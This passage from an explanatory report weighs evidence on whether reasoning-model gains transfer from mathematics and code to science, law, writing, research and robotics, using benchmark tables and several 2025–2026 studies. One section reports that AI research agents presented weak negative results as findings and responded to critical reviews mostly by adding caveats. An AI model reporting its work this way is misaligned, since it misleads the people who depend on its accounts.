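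Different models can also have different slopes on the same benchmark. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The larger model gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, a test of using tools to help customers. The slopes showed no consistent trend across models released in different half-years, but later models scored higher with the same number of tokens. Epoch AI gives an example of this progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To score about 27%, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December.

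Longer reasoning chains also account for much of the advantage reasoning models had from the start. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes was its base model. He separated the reasoning model's gain at equal output length from its further gain when it wrote more.

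| Benchmark | Points gained at equal length | Further points from longer chains |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 |

At equal length, the gain in science was slightly larger than in mathematics. Mathematics pulled ahead because longer chains helped it much more.

### Gains outside mathematics

Before reasoning models, users could get a chain of thought by asking a model to work step by step. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of step-by-step and direct answers from 110 papers. Working step by step raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

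Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, up to 95% of the gain from writing out steps came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's answer. The steps mainly helped models carry out calculations, which a separate solver did better. But none of the 14 was a reasoning model, so the results do not show what models can do after learning to use long chains of thought.

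Microsoft's Eureka study, *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), tested that next generation by running five reasoning models and four conventional models on eight benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks were NP-hard problems, which no known method solves quickly in every large case. In 3SAT, the solver looks for true and false values that satisfy a list of conditions. In the travelling salesman problem, it looks for the shortest route through a set of points. The table compares average scores for the conventional model GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1.

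| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 7.3% | 73.3% |
| Omni-MATH (mathematics) | 26.9% | 67.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 48.1% | 76.7% |
| Calendar planning | 27.9% | 86.1% |
| 3SAT | 13.0% | 88.9% |
| Travelling salesman | 10.2% | 45.8% |
| Mazes | 45.1% | 80.0% |
| Spatial maps | 66.4% | 83.8% |

Scores improved most on 3SAT, and more on calendar planning than on Omni-MATH. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that reasoning models improve only in mathematics and code. However, OpenAI has not disclosed what o1 was trained on, and developers can easily generate and grade 3SAT problems, so training on a broader range of tasks could explain some of the gains. The two models also differ in ways other than the length of their answers.

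The gains from extra compute were uneven, even within a benchmark. On GPQA, the reasoning models scored above 90% in physics but lower in chemistry and biology, where they used more tokens. As calendar problems got harder, the models wrote longer chains and their accuracy held up fairly well. On the travelling salesman problem, chains stopped getting longer at about the sixth of eight difficulty levels, and accuracy fell quickly.

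Balachandran and colleagues also gave GPT-4o up to 256 attempts per problem, with a perfect checker to pick the best. Its score rose from 42% to 95% on easy travelling salesman problems but barely changed on hard ones. Its AIME score rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts.

GPT-4o scored 74.2% on GPQA, close to o1's average, when a question counted as correct if any of five attempts was right. Balachandran and colleagues suggest that a conventional model could nearly match the best reasoning model on this benchmark if it learned to recognise its best answer. But five random guesses at one of GPQA's four-option questions would include the right answer 76% of the time. On 3SAT, where guessing rarely works, GPT-4o scored only 35.1% by the same measure.

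By 2026, the differences between types of reasoning looked smaller on at least one test. *GIM* (2026) measured how much models gained from raising the thinking level from low to medium. If a model had a 50% chance of solving a problem, the gains would raise that chance to roughly 60% for spatial problems, 59% for quantitative problems, 58% for logical problems and 54% for constraint-satisfaction problems. Going from the high to the extra-high setting made almost no difference to GPT-5.4 Pro.

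### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 typically used four to six times as many reasoning tokens on items it got wrong as on items it got right. This doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because models reason longer on harder problems and also get more of them wrong.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to find out when longer reasoning does harm. In one, the model has to count an apple and an orange in a prompt that also contains irrelevant probabilities or computer code. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 80% and 90% when the researchers asked for more. Because the question stayed the same, this is good evidence that the extra reasoning caused the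 errors.

DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, was less accurate in its longer answers when it chose their length. On questions with five distractions, its shortest answers were right about 70% of the time and its longest about 30%. This drop did not appear when the researchers set the budget, so R1's long answers may have resulted from confusion rather than caused it.

Zebra puzzles are closer to the logic that reasoning training should improve. When the models chose how long to think, Opus 4, o3 and R1 all did worse on their longer answers, in which they often tried one hypothesis after another and doubted sound deductions. When their thinking budget was fixed, the results were mixed. o3 resisted the distractions in the counting task fairly well. But it did poorly on trivial questions worded like famous paradoxes, a mistake it would not make if it followed the logical form of the question, and it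 improved when distractions made the paradox harder to recognise.

Gema and colleagues also found that longer thinking did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks. They built their own tasks to expose failures, so the results show that longer thinking can lower accuracy, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

### Facts that a model cannot work out

A model that never learned a minor official's birthday can't work it out from the question. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) argues mathematically that if nothing in the question implies the answer, further processing by the same model cannot add information about it.

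In one study, 14 reasoning models answered factual questions without access to search. At higher effort settings, o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers on one benchmark rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. Longer reasoning often made models guess more. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors on that benchmark were on questions it had declined to answer at lower effort.

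Thinking can still help a model use the knowledge it has. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort, but no more at high effort. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) found that raising the effort from low to high increased the share of verifiable references from 78.3% to 84.8%. The model may have left out references it had low confidence in, which requires no new facts.

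### Writing and legal judgement

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Write*, compared models with thinking turned off and on. (For the 30-billion-parameter model, these were two separately trained versions.)

| Model | WritingBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 → 71.8 | 20.9 → 67.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78.2 → 79.1 | 24.6 → 73.9 |

Both models could have improved by much more than a point on writing, since GPT-5 scored 85.9 on WritingBench, although the writing scores did have less room to rise. The researchers found that reasoning models mostly planned when they wrote and rarely checked a draft or backtracked, although they did both in mathematics. This counts against Tamay Besiroglu's argument for general reasoning, since the models had these skills but mostly did not use them on new material.

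Models could learn to revise their writing, however. Liu and colleagues created 3,000 examples in which a model writes a draft, finds problems with it and revises it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 writing tasks judged by another language model. The WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 83.8. Reinforcement learning without the examples reached 78.4, so more than half of the gain may not have depended on learning to revise. Language models also score WritingBench, so some of the improvement could come from learning what such judges score highly.

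A flat score across effort settings can also mean that the model did not reason for longer at the higher settings. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026), o3 scored about the same at low, medium and high effort when asked for research ideas, but it used about the same number of tokens at each setting.

In law, longer thinking has had erratic effects. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (2026) asked five leading models to predict the prosecutor's decision in 100 criminal cases, with eight attempts per case at each thinking budget. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at medium effort and Claude Opus 4.6 with 1,024 thinking tokens. GPT-5.4 got its best score on one measure with no added thinking, and its performance fell sharply at the highest setting. Longer thinking raised its score on one class of decision from 0.54 to 0.78, but its score on another fell to 0.24 at the highest setting. With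 only 25 cases in each class, some of the variation could be chance, but the scores don't show the steady rise common in mathematics.

### What uneven returns mean for each position

Flat curves in recall and creative writing are compatible with general logical reasoning, because Barber's option A covers only tasks bound by logic. The calendar planning and 3SAT results also fit this view. The prosecution results are harder to reconcile with it, since deciding how the law applies to facts is largely a logical task. Perhaps the models didn't know enough law. Researchers could test this by putting the relevant statutes and guidelines in the prompt and measuring again whether longer thinking helps. If accuracy then rose steadily with more tokens, missing knowledge was probably the obstacle.

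The writing experiment is most consistent with partial transfer. Checking and revising did not carry over from mathematics to writing on their own, but a model learned to use them in writing from a few thousand examples, about as many as Helen Toner expected developers to need for a new domain.

If reasoning training generalises little, the steep returns to inference compute in mathematics could come from the amount of training there, and the gains on planning and 3SAT from undisclosed training on similar problems. A flat curve, where extra inference compute barely improves results in a domain, is weak evidence that training generalises little. Ord's comparison for science suggests that training can improve a model's answers in a domain without making longer answers more useful.

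### Whether better verifiers have narrowed the difference

If models could reliably judge their own answers, repeated attempts would help in law and writing as they do in code. Bangji Yang's group (not the one that trained a model on knights-and-knaves puzzles) tested how reliably inexpensive models could do this as of October 2026. Five models each wrote three programs for each of 100 contest problems, and at least one program was correct in 457 of the 500 sets. When each model judged its own programs, it submitted a correct one in 376 sets. Choosing the program that passed the most examples from the problem statement produced a correct submission in 453 sets.

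The judges fell short mostly because they sometimes failed to return a usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised their total to 437. In mathematics, where there were no tests to run, judging with the same fallback gave 186 correct answers, compared with 182 for majority voting, a difference that could easily be chance.

Model judges have not helped much in law either. *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè, 2025) compared trained verifiers with majority voting on five sets of multiple-choice questions. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model making 16 attempts, the verifiers did about as well as voting or slightly worse on four sets. On the fifth, where each question had 32 options, the best verifier gave a relative gain of 12.4%, which was only about two percentage points because accuracy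 was around 20%.

That verifier had learned from mathematics, which somewhat supports Ross Taylor's hope that the ability to judge will carry over to other fields. But among verifiers of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one trained on several subjects, including law, consistently beat one trained only on mathematics. A 70-billion-parameter verifier trained partly on legal data also matched or beat general-purpose ones. Like reasoning, the ability to judge seems to transfer partly and to benefit from training in the domain.

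In these experiments, model judges narrowed the gap more when they supplied rewards during training, as in *R2-Write*, than when they chose among finished answers. The judges were much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a leading model might choose better. But John Schulman still said in 2026 that models could not check themselves well enough.

Even a perfect judge needs finished attempts to compare. Yang and colleagues also tested agents that use apps to complete tasks, where actions such as sending a message may be impossible to undo. The models could only compare plans before acting, and doing so lowered their success rate by more than four points on average. Two of the five models often failed to produce a usable plan or choice, so the result is weak evidence about how useful such comparisons could be. But court cases and elections present the same obstacle, since they can't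 be run several times to compare the outcomes.

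## What the strongest models show across domains

The transfer experiments mostly used small models, which researchers can train under controlled conditions. Leading models have had far more reinforcement learning, so their results are better evidence of what scaling produces, though it is harder to tell what caused each improvement.

A model's ability can vary across domains, and so can its rate of improvement. In *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr suggests, as a starting point rather than a literal claim, that AI is much better in some domains than others but improves at a similar rate in all of them. If transfer is broad, a model may still be weak in a domain that is hard or that developers came to late, but when its developer makes it much better at mathematics, it should also improve noticeably in domains where the developer did no extra work.

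### One score for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score for each model. Its statistical method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each benchmark, an S-shaped curve relates a model's ECI, *C*, to its expected score:

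expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

*D* is the benchmark's difficulty, the ECI at which a model should score 50%, and *s* is the steepness of the curve. Suppose two benchmarks have a difficulty of 160, but one has a steepness of 0.1 and the other 0.3. A model whose ECI improves from 150 to 170 goes from 27% to 73% on the first and from 5% to 95% on the second. The same gain in general ability can therefore produce very different gains on two benchmarks.

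Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its index since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

Epoch AI also calculates the index for separate domains. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but led in software engineering with 167. If the domain scales are comparable, Astra's six-point gap between mathematics and software engineering equals about five months of progress at the usual rate. That gap is fairly small, but both domains have plenty of problems that a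 computer can grade.

The index also can't establish that capability itself is improving evenly. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always stands for the same change in temperature.

### Why scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The median is 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

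Several studies have tested whether a single dimension explains most of the differences in models' benchmark scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one dimension accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five older benchmarks, compared with the 40% to 60% typical of human intelligence tests. The figure is 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 79% for 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks in *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026). It is only about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covers a more varied set of benchmarks, including video, games and computer use.

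Epoch AI's article describes two possible worlds that would produce this pattern. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it transfers broadly to all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers train models across many domains because customers want models that can do many things.

If developers steadily improve models in every domain, scores in different domains can be strongly correlated without any transfer between them. Suppose models' mathematics and law scores both rise every year, so that release date explains three quarters of the variation in each, and the remaining variation in one is unrelated to the remaining variation in the other. The two scores will have a correlation of 0.75 even if training in mathematics never helps with law.

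Zhu's results suggest that release date explains part of the pattern, since it accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. After Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the main factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Some models are therefore better across the benchmarks than others released at the same time. This could reflect a general reasoning skill, but a large, expensive model also tends to beat a small, cheap one at nearly everything.

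Epoch AI found a weaker second dimension, which it named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Models high on this dimension are good at office tasks and computer use but relatively bad at video and the hardest mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored lowest. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. The dimension was only borderline significant, but Lee's later comparison of Astra and Fable 5.1 shows a similar division between the two companies.

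### Anthropic's single curve

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, claims that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". Anthropic argues from this that progress is unlikely to stall soon, and suggests that models may eventually acquire research taste, as they have other abilities they once lacked.

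Some of the evidence comes from tasks with a fixed target. When Anthropic asked models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, the average speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

Models have also improved at less clearly defined work. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. Anthropic also found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A Claude judge, given the outcome of each session, rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 above the researcher's 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview the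 following April, the figure was 64%.

Success on open-ended coding rose from 26% to 76%, a ninefold increase in the odds, while the odds of suggesting a better step than the researcher rose only 1.7-fold. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because the mix of coding tasks may have changed and Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong for the judgement test. That test covered only 129 moments, so the real gain in judgement could be anywhere from about 1 to 25 percentage points. Even so, the figures do not show that both abilities improved at the same rate.

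Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals. Nearly all its measurements concern software and AI research, where it has strong reasons to train its models heavily. Even if every skill in that work improved together, that would be little evidence of how fast models were improving at law.

### Proofs, physics and ciphers

The mathematical results of 2026 are the clearest evidence of how far models have come in one domain. AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI has published results on long-standing problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory.

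Claude is a general-purpose model family that writes code and drafts business plans, unlike AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. But developers train models like Claude heavily on mathematics, so evidence of transfer has to come from what the same models can do in other domains.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Physicists derive results mathematically, so the field is close to mathematics, and the transfer is much like that from mathematics to science in the small-model experiments.

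General-purpose models have also solved historical ciphers, which seem further from mathematics because they require knowledge of old languages and handwriting conventions as well as logical search. However, ciphers are unusually easy to check. A wrong key almost always produces gibberish, so a model can try many keys and recognise success without an expert. Researchers have also trained models on artificial ciphers, as in the SynLogic experiment, so a historical cipher may be a harder version of a familiar puzzle.

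### Research without a fixed target

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their main evidence is a study by Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results.

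The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and access to the web. They completed all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents finished early and spent less than half of their model budget.

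The failures are relevant to Tamay Besiroglu's argument that skills such as checking work and abandoning a bad approach apply everywhere. The agents had both habits but did not use them well on a project lasting days. They asked other AI systems for dozens of reviews, none of which recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the authors later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. They also backtracked from small mistakes, but they gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards.

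Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own methods. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so the model or software is unlikely to be the main explanation.

The study is good evidence that a gap exists, but not that it is growing, because it measured open-ended research at only one point in time. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which could show whether the gap is growing.

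Anthropic reports what looks like the opposite result. Its agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, compared with about 23% for two human researchers in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always measure whether an experiment had helped. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The two studies are consistent if agents are now excellent at research that has a measurable score to improve, and much worse when they must decide what would count as an answer.

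### OpenAI's results by type of work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives agents' success rates on real tasks assigned by the company's researchers. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The table combines OpenAI's rates for several types of work with rates reported by iXBT and by TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

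| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Agents did worst at writing serving code, even though engineers can test whether it works and measure its speed. They succeeded more than two thirds of the time at communication, for which it is much harder to write a verifier. Progress here is therefore uneven in a way that the difference between verifiable and open-ended tasks doesn't explain. One likely reason is that serving code is harder to write than a progress update, because it has to work with many other parts of a large production system. Comparing tasks of equal length would show how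 much of the difference remains.

Gwern Branwen expected developers to extend reasoning models to every important domain quickly if models could help set up the verifiers. OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 29% of environment-building tasks in late 2026, so extending models this way probably still needs a lot of human work.

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. Researchers who have learned what agents are good at will avoid hopeless tasks, which raises the success rate, but those who trust agents more may give them harder tasks, which lowers it.

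Even so, work inside companies looks harder for AI than benchmark tasks. Anthropic cites the evaluator METR's finding that Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours. Six months later, OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they received. The models and tasks differ, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds the same discrepancy in data from OpenAI and Google. Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers choose tasks a computer can mark as passed or failed, while real work is messier.

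### Professional work and robots

Results for professional work are also mixed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

If one ability governed everything, the same model should lead in most domains. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores for three leading models on a software engineering test and a test of business workflows:

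| Model | FrontierSWE v2 (software) | AutomationBench (business workflows) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% | 51.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.2% | 53.9% |

Gemini 4 Carbon came last in software and first in business workflows, where it beat Astra by 12.5 points. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, does better in law, passing a benchmark's legal assignments at more than twice the rate of Fable 5.2, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law, but found it weak at software engineering.

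These differences are easier to explain if each developer has put more work into some domains than others. The differences do not rule out a large shared component of ability, because each of these models is far better than its predecessors in all of these fields.

Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test in which models control a simulated two-armed robot, while Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%. Astra's score was therefore only 6% of the way from Fable 5.1's to Fable 5.2's, compared with about two thirds of the way in software engineering. A general improvement in reasoning can't easily explain both figures, so Anthropic probably improved something more specific, such as how the model interprets camera images.

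One-off trials add some evidence about unusual tasks. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this, but the model read the code of two existing apps, worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games on its first try. The task appeared new, but it relied on reading and writing code, which are among the skills that developers train most.

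Mollick also asked the model to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. It compared 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and produced a newsletter for equipment sales staff. Without sales figures, this work is evidence of wide-ranging ability but not of commercial judgement.

### What undisclosed training data hides

Developers do not publish their full training mixtures, so any of these gains, such as an improvement in law, could come from transfer or from direct training.

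How people interpret the improvement then depends on what they already believed about transfer. Suppose there is an even chance that the developer trained the model directly on law, and that direct training would produce a high score 90% of the time. Someone who thinks a model without legal training would have only a 30% chance of scoring that high should conclude from a high score that direct training is 75% likely. Someone who expects strong transfer, and puts that chance at 80%, should raise their estimate of direct training only from 50% to 53%. Both have reasoned correctly, and the result gives neither much reason to change their mind about transfer.

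Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark and checking whether the results follow general capability. But outsiders can only guess what is unusual for a model. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when leading models do badly on them, which would make models look narrower than they are.

Partial disclosures are most useful when they show that a developer trained a model directly for the kind of work being tested. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the templates professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents. The model scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on OpenAI's GDPval v2 test, which uses projects in consulting, finance and design, but given this training, the gain is poor evidence of transfer from mathematics. OpenAI's version configured for lawyers did even better on the legal benchmark, which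 suggests that reasoning ability alone is not enough.

Statements about what a developer left out of training could be more valuable, but the wording matters. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 became better at controlling robots even on tasks it had never explicitly trained the model to do. This could mean that Anthropic did no robotics training, in which case the jump on RoboDojo would be strong evidence of transfer. It could also mean that Anthropic trained the model on some robot tasks and it improved on others, which would be generalisation within a domain. A statement that training included no robot data would rule out the second reading.

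OpenAI has published figures for how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining, before any later training. These figures bear on how much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then improved from GPT-5.3 onward, with a very large gain by GPT-6.2.

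If the figures are right, most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came from longer reasoning and from training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. The gains from that period are therefore better evidence of what reinforcement learning can do than those of 2026, although the tasks OpenAI used are still unknown. The 2026 gains are harder to attribute to reinforcement learning because better pretraining can improve many domains at once, and the chess experiments suggest that better pretraining also increases the gains from later reinforcement learning. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on, and the change in how its models divide text into tokens may also have affected the comparison.
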